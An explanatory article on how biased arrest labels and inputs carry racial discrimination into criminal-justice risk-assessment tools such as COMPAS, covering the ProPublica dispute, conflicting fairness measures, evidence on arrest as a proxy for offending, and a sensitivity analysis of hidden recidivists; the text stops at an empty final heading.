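# Bias in, bias out: how biased labels and coded data carry discrimination into risk-assessment algorithms

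## What a risk-assessment algorithm is trained on

A risk-assessment instrument turns facts about a person or a case into a score for the chance of a future event. In criminal justice that event is usually a new arrest, and judges, probation officers and prison staff read the scores. The simplest instruments are checklists on which an officer adds up points. Others are machine-learning models, whose formulas a computer works out from thousands of past cases. American parole boards have used risk instruments since the 1930s, according to the law professor Sandra Mayson's 2019 article *Bias In, Bias Out*, but the instruments spread to bail hearings, charging, sentencing, supervision and police patrols only in the 2010s. Her title adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", which means that a program's results are only as good as its data. The worry about risk scores is that records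 of past arrests reflect past discrimination, and that a formula fitted to those records will pass it on to new defendants.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, where judges received risk scores at sentencing. Two years later, more than a hundred civil rights organisations urged courts to stop using risk-assessment tools before trial. *Critical Case Studies* (2026), guidance from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, takes agencies through three hypothetical decisions about AI software, including one about tools for classifying people in state prisons. The cases indicate that prison systems are still considering such tools in 2026, but not how many use them.

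### From past cases to a score

The public argument about risk-assessment algorithms centres on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company equivant, formerly Northpointe, built and sells it.

The developers used old cases because they needed people whose later history they could look up. For the general recidivism scale, Northpointe's *FAQ Document* describes the sample as people at presentence investigation or probation intake, meaning they were awaiting a sentence or starting probation. The outcome was whether a person was arrested for any misdemeanour or felony within two years. That recorded yes or no is the label, the answer a model is trained to reproduce for each case.

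The inputs come from official records and an interview. According to the company's documentation, as summarised in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), they cover criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Critics have sometimes described the score as a product of 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of those items record a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk.

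The next step is fitting, in which a regression, a standard statistical procedure, gives each input a weight so that the weighted total comes as close as possible to the labels in the old cases. An input that often went together with a new arrest gets a large weight, regardless of why the two went together. The software then converts the total into a whole number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

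In Broward County, Florida, courts have used the score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angwin and colleagues describe two people booked into jail there. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 with a friend. She scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse burglary.

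One pair of defendants proves little about an instrument, and across large groups COMPAS does sort people to a useful degree. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, studied 16,303 people who entered probation in 2009. The share with a new arrest rose with each score, from 9.1% of those who scored 1 to 64.1% of those who scored 10. But this study also counted arrests, and no one observed whether a person had committed a crime in either the old cases or the New York study.

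### What the label stands for

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this gap, which Jacobs and Wallach set out to bring into computer science. A construct is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. To measure it, they pick something they can observe and assume a link between the two. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the harm people attribute to unfair algorithms comes from that assumption, because developers then treat the measurement as if it were the construct.

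Their first example is measuring a person's height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors are random, some too high and some too low, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Because these errors depend on gender, averaging more profiles will not remove them.

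For reoffending, the true outcome Y* is whether a person commits a new offence, and the proxy label Y is whether the police record a new arrest. The two can differ in both directions, since most crimes never lead to an arrest and some arrests are mistaken. Label bias is a systematic gap between Y* and Y, and it matters most when the gap is wider for one group than for another.

Suppose that 40 in every 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and that police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. If the inputs differ between the groups, as they nearly always do, a model fitted to these records will tend to rate the more heavily policed group as about twice as risky. Collecting more records will not help. Nor will testing the model on fresh records from the same police force, because the test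 will contain the same gap and the model will appear accurate. (Real arrest data do depart from offending, most plainly for marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at similar rates.)

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, and validity is the degree to which they measure the intended construct. As an example of poor reliability, Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Arrest records are fairly reliable, since two clerks who look up the same file will usually report the same thing, but their validity is weak. Comparing one risk-assessment instrument with another may well fail to expose this weakness. If both were trained on arrests, their scores will agree, and the agreement will look like evidence of validity.

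The same problem occurs in health care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, examined a model that hospitals and insurers could use to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs cost the most. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, because access to care was unequal, and they made up only 18% of the patients the model picked. The result would have been the same even if the cost records were completely accurate.

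Bias can also enter through the inputs, even when the label is sound. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that she could infer almost nothing from three past arrests on a Black man's record, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. She saw three arrests on a white man's record as a real warning. A formula that gives every past arrest the same weight will overstate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's.

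Finally, bias can enter through the selection of cases. For a separate COMPAS scale, which predicts how defendants behave before trial, the developers used data on 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). All of them were released after their assessment, most under supervision. The data include no outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, because no one could observe what they would have done if released. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when the outcome is known only for cases that received a particular earlier decision. Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. A perfect record of every offence would remove label bias, but the Kent County sample would still leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

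### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 Angwin and colleagues, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica, alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black people. As *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they obtained the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept only the pretrial cases, and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, following the definition used by COMPAS's developer, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of it. The table gives their counts as published, including the effects of a data-processing mistake that Barenstein (2019) later identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

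| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| All defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scoring 5–10 who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

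The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who score as high risk, an error that could deprive them of their liberty. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who score as low risk, an error in the defendant's favor. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

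In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company said it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It based its defence on the bottom row of the table, which shows that Black and white defendants in the same risk category had roughly the same chance of a new arrest, with the chance for Black defendants if anything slightly higher. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Calibration applies the same idea to every score, so that people with a given score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. ProPublica itself found that COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with accuracy of 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white ones.

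Both sides had calculated correctly. The two kinds of equality conflict whenever the recorded rearrest rates differ, as a hypothetical instrument applied in Broward County shows. For both Black and white defendants, 60% of the people it flags as high risk will have a new arrest, and it misses 30% of the people who will have one. Of every 100 Black defendants, 51 will have a new arrest, and the instrument flags about 36 of them. For those 36 to make up 60% of the people flagged, it must also flag 24 of the 49 who will have no new arrest, which is a false positive rate of 49%. Of every 100 white defendants, 39 will have a new arrest, and the instrument flags about 27 of them. It must then also flag about 18 of the 61 who will have no new arrest, which is a false positive rate of 30%.

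In general, if p is the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share of flagged people who have one, and m the false negative rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If v and m are equal for both groups, the group with the higher p must have a higher false positive rate. The false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have equal rearrest rates or the prediction is perfect. Mayson credits Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg, among other researchers, with the formal proofs. A developer can shift the disparity by moving the cut-off for one group, but then a high score no longer means the same thing for everyone. Neither side's measure guarantees statistical parity, under which an equal share of each group would score as high risk. In Broward County the shares were 59% and 35%.

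Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute was really about values, not mathematics. Predictive parity reflects the belief that a score should mean the same thing for everybody, while equal error rates reflect the belief that the burden of mistakes should be comparable across groups. Which matters more is a moral and political choice, and they complain that the statistical form of the debate hid that choice from the people with the most to lose.

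ProPublica and Northpointe both assumed, without discussing it, that rearrest showed who had reoffended. But a "false positive" in the table is a person with no recorded arrest, who may have offended without being caught, and some of the "correct" predictions may be arrests of innocent people. The 51% and 39% rearrest rates, from which the whole dispute follows, are therefore proxies for reoffending. If heavier policing accounts for part of the difference between them, the true error rates differ from those in the table. Later reanalyses of COMPAS have tried to estimate how they differ by treating rearrest as a mismeasured outcome. Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues, whom Mayson quotes, admit that neither ProPublica's methods nor Northpointe's, nor their own, can directly measure the bias in the underlying data.

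### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson accepts the arithmetic and draws a much wider conclusion from it, arguing that all prediction works like a mirror. It finds patterns in the past and assumes that they will continue. If Black people were arrested more often in the past data, any competent forecast will predict more arrests for them in future. This is as true of a judge's hunch as of an algorithm, although the hunch reflects the past less clearly.

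She insists on separating two possible causes of a racial gap in the records. Police may have arrested one group more often relative to its offending, which would distort the record. Or the groups may really offend at different rates for a given crime, which she attributes, where it occurs, to segregation and poverty and not to any innate propensity. People in the debate tend to assume one cause without saying so, but the right response depends on which it is.

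Based on that distinction, she rejects three popular remedies. One is to remove race and everything that correlates with it from the algorithm's inputs. If the event to be predicted correlates with race, so will any facts that predict it, and a developer can remove the correlation only by ruining the prediction. The New Orleans example suggests that ignoring race can even hurt Black defendants, because a formula that could weigh arrests differently by race would lower their scores.

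Another remedy is to adjust the outputs until some measure is equal across groups. If the records are distorted, this requires knowing by how much, and hardly anybody does. If rates of offending differ between groups, equal error rates will probably require separate cut-offs. A court might have to call white defendants high risk from a 15% chance of rearrest and Black defendants only from 25%, so a person with a 20% chance would be high risk if white but not if Black. Mayson regards this as giving up on risk assessment while pretending to do it. She also warns of a practical problem, citing Richard Berk's work on juvenile justice data. When Berk forced equal shares of Black and white juveniles into the group forecast to be arrested for violence, the algorithm missed 92% of such arrests among white juveniles and 98% among Black juveniles. Most violent crime occurs within racial groups, so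 the harm could fall more heavily on Black victims.

Mayson's practical warning is weaker than it sounds, since she says only that equalising error rates *might* increase the burden on Black communities, depending on the numbers. Her conceptual argument is also open to question. She calls it nonsensical to demand equal treatment for people with the same eventual outcome, because nobody knows the outcome at the time. Jacobs and Wallach treat the same demand as one of several legitimate ideas of fairness, and their view seems better when a high score can mean jail. A person can object to how an institution distributes its mistakes without assuming that anyone could have foreseen each one.

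The last remedy on her list is to stop using the algorithms. Judges would then go back to predicting the same events from the same criminal histories, but with their own prejudices added and no formula to inspect. She cites a 2016 review that found structured assessments more accurate than unstructured ones, but concedes that the evidence is not conclusive. In one experiment, untrained volunteers did nearly as well as COMPAS.

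She first proposes changing the label. Courts should stop predicting "any arrest", because most arrests are for minor matters and this is the category where she most suspects racial distortion. They should predict serious crime instead, but this is not always possible. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not forecast violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and she argues that the state cannot use those risks to justify coercion at all.

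Where a risk is measurable, the default response should be support, such as help with housing, work or treatment, with detention only for the few who pose an acute threat. A false positive then does the person little harm. Her best example is a federal re-entry court in Philadelphia that admits only people at medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Of all its participants, 15% had a new arrest or lost their parole, against 35.8% of comparable people outside the programme. These figures are encouraging but weak evidence, because they come from the court's own annual report and people who join such a programme may differ from those who don't.

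The strongest objection to Mayson's defence of accurate scores concerns the period before this support exists. The legal scholar Aziz Huq describes risk instruments as "mechanisms to allocate coercion", which is how COMPAS was used in Broward County. As long as high scores make detention more likely, more accurate scores will lead to more detention for whichever group has more recorded arrests. Mayson replies that the two views are compatible because Huq is writing about the allocation of coercion and she is writing about the measurement of risk. They are compatible in theory, but she also gives evidence against relying on that in practice. She reports that under "focused deterrence", a style of policing that is supposed to combine offers of help with threats of punishment, "the carrot tends to get lost". Bernard Harcourt, a longstanding critic of actuarial justice, would abandon prediction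 in law enforcement, partly because he expects its racial effects to compound over time. These objections do not refute Mayson's account of where the disparity comes from, but they do mean that her defence of accurate scores holds only where a court has changed what it does with them.

Mayson's argument also holds only where the data fairly represent the crime in question. In Broward County and several other datasets, Black people had higher arrest rates for violent offences. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, two researchers who study risk assessment, interpret such a gap as a difference in offending. Mayson says she has neither the data nor the expertise to judge whether it is. Yet under her rule, a court should predict where the data fairly represent the crime and abstain where they do not, so it needs some idea of how closely arrests track crimes.

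## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Arrest records measure some crimes more accurately than others. The owner of a stolen car usually calls the police, but marijuana possession has no victim to report it. Either offence leads to an arrest only after several people make decisions, and each decision can keep a guilty person out of the records or put an innocent person in them.

### From offence to record

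*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes criminal justice as a funnel, with all offences at the top and prison sentences at the bottom. An offence moves down the funnel only if someone reports it or the police discover it. For assaults and thefts, this depends mostly on victims and witnesses, while for drug possession and drunk driving it depends mostly on the police, who choose where to patrol and whom to stop.

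The police never hear about many crimes. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of Americans about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses the survey to estimate that the police heard about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property ones. The share was 75% for car theft, 40% for simple assault (roughly, assault without a weapon or serious injury) and 24% for rape or sexual assault. Some victims did not report the crime because they feared reprisals, and others because they thought the police would do nothing or the matter was too trivial. The figures for individual offences are unreliable, since the figure for rape or sexual assault was 46% a year earlier and the 2024 estimates use only half the usual sample.

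Once the police know of an offence, they decide whether to record it and how hard to investigate. They often have to work out who did it, which is harder when the victim and the offender are strangers. An officer who catches someone in the act can make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning. The warning usually is not recorded, so a person who gets one has the same label as a person who did nothing.

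Sometimes the police know who the offender is and have enough evidence but make no arrest, for example because the offender has died, the victim refuses to cooperate, or the prosecutor declines the case. American police call this clearance by exceptional means. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of the rapes in its FBI data were cleared this way. The police can also arrest the wrong person, and these data don't show which arrests were mistaken.

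After an arrest, prosecutors decide whether to charge, and a court decides whether to convict. These decisions remove some mistaken arrests, but also guilty people whose cases collapsed, perhaps because a witness did not turn up. A developer who uses conviction instead of arrest as the label therefore mislabels fewer innocent people as offenders but misses more guilty ones.

### What unequal detection does to a label

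People who reoffend without a new arrest are "hidden recidivists", in the phrase of Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, who use the idea to re-examine COMPAS. Call their share of all the reoffenders in a group the miss rate. If the police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended, then

P(Y = 1 | group) = (1 − miss rate) × P(Y* = 1 | group).

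Suppose again that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but that each of them does so once and the gap in policing is narrower. Police make an arrest for 50% of offences in group A and 35% in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are then 0.5 × 40% = 20% for A and 0.35 × 40% = 14% for B, so an accurate model of arrests will rate group A as about 1.4 times as risky as group B.

Reoffending rates cannot be calculated from arrest records alone. Records showing 20% and 14% would also result if the police caught half the reoffenders in both groups, and 40% of group A but only 28% of group B reoffended. Mayson wants people to distinguish differences in policing from differences in reoffending, which requires a count of offences that does not come from the police.

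The paper calls the assumption of no false arrests implausible and adopts it to keep the algebra short. Without it, the formula gains a term for people the police arrested even though they had not reoffended. If that happened to 3% of the non-reoffenders in group A, the recorded rate would rise from 20% to 21.8%, and about one in twelve of the people labelled as reoffenders would be innocent.

The label also covers a period in which a person can offend more than once. If every reoffender in the example committed five offences, and their group's chance of arrest applied independently to each one, about 97% of the reoffenders in group A and 88% of those in group B would have at least one arrest. The ratio between the groups would shrink from 1.4 to 1.1. Unequal policing therefore distorts the labels of occasional offenders most. Real offenders vary more than this example assumes, however. Fogliato,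 Xiang and colleagues cite research on a small group who commit more than a hundred crimes a year and run a low risk of arrest for each.

### Drugs, drink and speeding

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which people report their own drug use, provides a measure of marijuana use that doesn't depend on police records. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) used the survey to estimate how many days a year the Black and white residents of each county used marijuana, given their age, sex and poverty level. They calculated an enforcement rate for each group by dividing the number of incidents in police records by that estimate. The ratio of the two rates would be 1 if the police recorded the same fraction of each group's use.

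In about 70% of the 2,084 counties with data for 2017 to 2019, the arrest rate for Black residents was more than twice the rate for white residents. Some evidence suggests that Black respondents under-report their drug use in surveys more than white respondents do, but Butcher and colleagues judge this effect too small to explain the gap.

Where people buy the drug is a better explanation, though only a partial one. Among male users aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35% of Black users last bought it in a public place, compared with 20% of white users. Black users also bought more often, on about ten days a month compared with seven for white users, and were more likely to buy from a stranger. When the researchers counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell from 1,494 to 574.

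This finding affects how much blame the police deserve, but it does little to make arrests a better measure of offending. If officers treat everyone they see alike but one group does more of its drug buying on the street, police will still miss a larger share of the other group's drug offences, and a model trained on arrests will treat that difference as a difference in risk. If a court is concerned specifically with public dealing, police records are a fairer measure, but the court should then describe the score as a prediction of public drug offences, not of reoffending in general.

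Legalisation has had a similar effect. Recorded incidents fell in all six states that Butcher and colleagues studied before and after a change in the law, but the enforcement ratio rose in four of them. Public and underage marijuana use remained illegal, and the survey suggests that public use may be more common among Black users. A label based on drug arrests can therefore become more racially skewed even as the number of arrests falls.

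Racial disparities in enforcement extend beyond marijuana. The enforcement rate for drunk driving was more than twice as high for Black people in 73% of counties with data, and the rate for public drunkenness was more than twice as high in 62%.

Speeding allows a stricter test, because a phone can measure the offence directly. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) matched GPS records from 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft to speeding citations. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), there was no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

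The study attributes the gap to animus against minorities, because differences in accidents and repeat offending could not explain it. The evidence for animus is weaker than the evidence for the gap, since ruling out two explanations does not establish an officer's motive. These percentages also cannot be used directly in the formula for rearrest, because a citation is not an arrest. But a traffic stop can lead to a search, which the police usually need to find drugs. Butcher and colleagues could not tell how many of their marijuana cases began with a traffic stop, because the FBI data do not record what prompted the search.

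### Violent crime

Arrests for violent crime should be a less biased measure of offending than other arrests, because victims usually see the offender, the police have less freedom to ignore the offense, and the cases get more investigation. Skeem and Lowenkamp have called arrests for violence the most unbiased criterion available, and several recent evaluations of risk-assessment instruments have used them for that reason.

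The evidence for this view comes largely from victims' reports. In *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons*, Beck and Blumstein (2017) compared the race of offenders, as victims described them in 2010, with the race of the adults police arrested. Victims identified 54% of robbers as Black, and 52% of the people arrested for robbery were Black. For aggravated assault, the more serious kind, both figures were 32%. The figures differed slightly for rape (34% in victims' reports and 31% of arrests) and simple assault (28% and 30%). Beck and Blumstein conclude that arrest is a good proxy for involvement in non-fatal violent crime. They do not extend this conclusion to drug and weapons offences, for which they think arrests depend heavily on where the police patrol.

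*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) repeated the comparison with newer data and looked separately at incidents known to the police. For serious violence (rape, robbery and aggravated assault), Black people made up 36% of all offenders, 43% of offenders in incidents known to the police, and 36% of arrestees. Neither offender share differed from the arrestee share by a statistically significant amount. Hispanic people made up 12% of offenders in incidents known to the police but 21% of arrestees. Part of that gap may arise because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker is Hispanic.

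Matching shares show only that the errors balance on average across the country. They would look the same if the police arrested too few Black offenders in one city and too many in another. Beck's three percentages also suggest that two errors may cancel out, with victims reporting Black offenders more often and the police then arresting them less often. The survey is too small to establish this, but there are larger datasets on whether the police arrest Black offenders less often.

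Fogliato and colleagues took their data from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of each incident they know about, whether or not it led to an arrest. They used reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016 and kept nearly 3.5 million incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. They left out cases cleared by exceptional means. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

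| Offence | Incidents | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

For every offence, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, and for robbery they were almost twice as likely. If 10% of the people in each group committed an aggravated assault that the police knew about, 4.4% of Black people and 6.2% of white people would be arrested for one. A model trained on those arrests would rate the white group as 1.4 times as risky as the Black group. The distortion is as large as in the earlier example of groups A and B, but here it favours Black defendants.

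Much of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Tennessee, white offenders were 20 percentage points more likely to be arrested for simple assault. The police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of these cases, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender but 5% of those with a white one. Within each city, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures. Across the 16 states, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make arrests in a smaller share of cases, although a small gap often remained within a single agency.

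It is less clear why these agencies make fewer arrests. One explanation is that the police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, at least when the crime is less serious than murder or rape. Another is that people who distrust the police, often after years of heavy-handed policing, are less willing to help an investigation. The FBI data include too little about effort or cooperation to settle the matter. Differences in reporting could also contribute, because some agencies may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look high.

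Fogliato and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that controlled for the victim's race, the weapon, the setting, the police agency and other factors. Being white raised the odds of arrest by about 27% for robbery and only 3% to 4% for assault, and made no statistically significant difference for rape or murder. Earlier researchers had usually stopped at results like these, but this team also refit the model to different subsets of the cases. The estimated effect of race changed, though it should stay about the same if the model is correct. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested in incidents with white victims, but appeared less likely to be arrested in rapes and simple assaults with Black victims. The estimate also varied with the offender's age and the racial mix of offenders in the area. The researchers conclude that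 no single number describes the effect of race on arrest.

The direction of label bias therefore varies with the offence and the place. Arrests for drugs and drunk driving tend to overstate Black people's offending relative to white people's, while arrests for robbery and assault, at least in these 16 states, tend to understate it once the police know about the offence. Training data on assault arrests from Memphis alone would understate everyone's offending by about the same amount, but data from the whole of Tennessee would make Black offenders look safer than they are. Mayson suspected that racial distortion was worst in the category of "any arrest", and the drug evidence supports her. But that category mixes offences with opposite biases, so nobody can tell from the total whether it overstates or understates Black people's relative offending.

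*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) is less cautious, and concludes that arrest is a biased and therefore flawed measure of recidivism. Its evidence includes estimates that Black Americans are two to seven times as likely to be arrested as white Americans. These figures count arrests per person, not per offence, so they cannot separate unequal policing from unequal offending. The conclusion is well supported for drug offences, but the article's account of bias running in one direction does not fit the FBI data on violence.

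Those data are also ageing. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025*, agencies that send in incident-level reports now cover 89.5% of the population, so researchers could repeat the analysis for most of the country.

### Choosing a narrower label

Some instruments already predict a narrower outcome than arrest for any offense. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, gives one score for any new arrest and another for a new violent arrest. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, used in British courts and prisons, predicts a new conviction.

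Developers often defend risk-assessment tools by showing that two people with the same age, sex and arrest record get the same score. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) argues that this proves little if the chance of arrest is racially biased. Earlier, Zilka and colleagues calculated scores for 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of similar age, sex and arrest history. The average difference was small, at 1.1% of the scoring range for the any-arrest score, 0.9% for the violent-arrest score and 0.5% for the reconviction scale.

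The researchers then estimated the offences the police had missed. If 5% of a group's drug offences lead to an arrest, for example, 100 arrests correspond to 2,000 offences, 1,900 of them missing from the records. The researchers took the arrest rates from national surveys and assigned the missing offences to people in the sample partly at random. They then compared Black and white people with similar numbers of offences instead of similar numbers of arrests. Black people now scored higher than white people by 7.1% of the score range for any arrest, 4.7% for violent arrest and 4.5% for reconviction.

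The narrower scores did better, as one would expect if drug and drunk-driving arrests cause much of the problem, but a gap between Black and white people remained. The offences are simulated, and national arrest rates may not fit one Texas county, but the gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions. One cause of the gap is that all these tools use a person's criminal record as an input, and a new label cannot remove that cause.

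A violent-arrest label has its own problems. Violence is rarer and harder to predict, as Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found. The label also combines crimes with very different chances of arrest. In the FBI data, about one rape in four led to an arrest, compared with more than half of aggravated assaults. The model will therefore rate a person likely to commit a rape as lower risk than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that developers either correct for these differences in arrest rates or build instruments for one type of crime at a time, as some have done for violence between partners.

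Using conviction or imprisonment as the label brings in the decisions of prosecutors and judges. Beck and Blumstein measured how far the racial gap widens between arrest and prison. They divided the Black–white ratio among people arrested by the same ratio among people newly sent to prison, so a result below 1 means the gap widened after arrest. In 2011 the result was 0.95 for rape, 0.72 for drug possession and 0.57 for weapons offences. Differences in the seriousness of the crimes or in past records may explain some of the widening. Even so, for drugs and weapons, where police discretion already affects who gets arrested, replacing arrest with imprisonment would probably widen the racial gap in the labels.

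## Testing a risk score against a mismeasured outcome

A validation study tests a risk-assessment instrument by comparing people's scores with their later outcomes. In criminal justice, the outcome is usually a new arrest, which is also what the developers trained the instrument to predict. The study can therefore show whether the instrument predicts arrests poorly, but not whether arrests accurately reflect offending.

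In the earlier example, police arrest 50% of the reoffenders in group A and 35% of those in group B. Suppose 21% of the people who score 6 in each group are rearrested. The score is calibrated for rearrest and would pass a validation study. But a rearrest rate of 21% corresponds to a reoffending rate of 42% in group A and 60% in group B, so a court that detains everyone who scores 6 detains members of A at a much lower risk of reoffending than members of B. A score calibrated for reoffending would fail the same study. Group A would have a higher rearrest rate than group B at each score, and the researchers would conclude that the instrument underestimated A's risk.

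### Hidden recidivists in the COMPAS data

In their 2020 re-examination of COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues asked how many offences the police would need to have missed for a conclusion about fairness to change, without trying to estimate how many they had actually missed. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, and often use it to judge whether an unmeasured factor could overturn a medical or economic finding.

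The analysis has one main parameter, α, the share of a whole group who reoffended without a new arrest. (The earlier miss rate is a share of only the reoffenders, so it is always larger than α.) In ProPublica's data, 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants had a new arrest. Setting α at 0.12 for white defendants raises their reoffending rate to 51%, matching the rate for Black defendants. Equalising the rates tests a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates differ only because the groups reoffend at different rates. If that were right, the disparities in error rates should disappear once the reoffending rates are equal.

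With 2,454 white defendants, an α of 0.12 means 294 hidden recidivists. In ProPublica's table, they are among the people with no new arrest, and the correction moves them down a row. The number of them who had high scores, h, is unknown.

| White defendants | Score 1–4 | Score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence | 1,139 − (294 − h) | 349 − h |
| New offence | 461 + (294 − h) | 505 + h |

The true false positive rate is then (349 − h)/1,194, and the true false negative rate is (755 − h)/1,260. Because h can be anything from 0 to 294, each rate has a lowest and a highest possible value. In general, let N be the share of the group with no new arrest and F the share with no new arrest but a high score. Let R be the share with a new arrest and M the share with a new arrest but a low score. For a given α (no larger than F, as here),

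(F − α)/(N − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ F/(N − α)

M/(R + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (M + α)/(R + α).

The next table shows the two extremes and two cases in between. The last column is the share of people scoring 5 to 10 who reoffended.

| Hidden recidivists with high scores | False positive rate | False negative rate | High scorers who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% | 59% |
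| 23%, as among white defendants with no new arrest | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| 52%, as among white defendants with a new arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *White defendants, as recorded* | *23%* | *48%* | *59%* |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

Even with equal reoffending rates, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants in every row. If between 23% and 52% of the hidden recidivists had high scores, neither gap is smaller than the recorded one, and usually both are larger. Outside that range, one gap shrinks and the other grows. Northpointe's defence is also weaker, because a high score no longer means the same thing for both groups. In the third row, 77% of white defendants with high scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants.

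In the team's simulations, hidden recidivists were spread across the range of scores, which suggests that the extreme rows are unlikely. But the arrest data alone cannot rule them out. The bounds on another common measure, the AUC, are wider still. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for both groups when arrests are the outcome. With an α of 0.12, its true AUC for white defendants could be from 0.51 to 0.84.

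Besides ruling out false arrests, the analysis assumes that police catch every Black reoffender, so α represents the additional offending they miss among white defendants. The paper describes this assumption as a convenience that does not change the results qualitatively. But according to its supplement, without the assumption the bounds still hold for each group separately, while comparing the groups requires some limit on the number of reoffenders police miss in each.

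Suppose that 12% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, so that the two groups reoffended equally often. The false positive rate could then be anywhere from 27% to 60% for Black defendants and from 0% to 39% for white defendants. Because these ranges overlap, the data no longer show which group has the higher rate. The analysis does show, however, that equal reoffending would not by itself eliminate the disparities.

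The choice of 0.12 also relies on rearrest rates that are too high. Barenstein found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been rearrested. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but the α needed to equalise reoffending would have to be recalculated.

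### How few missing arrests change the result

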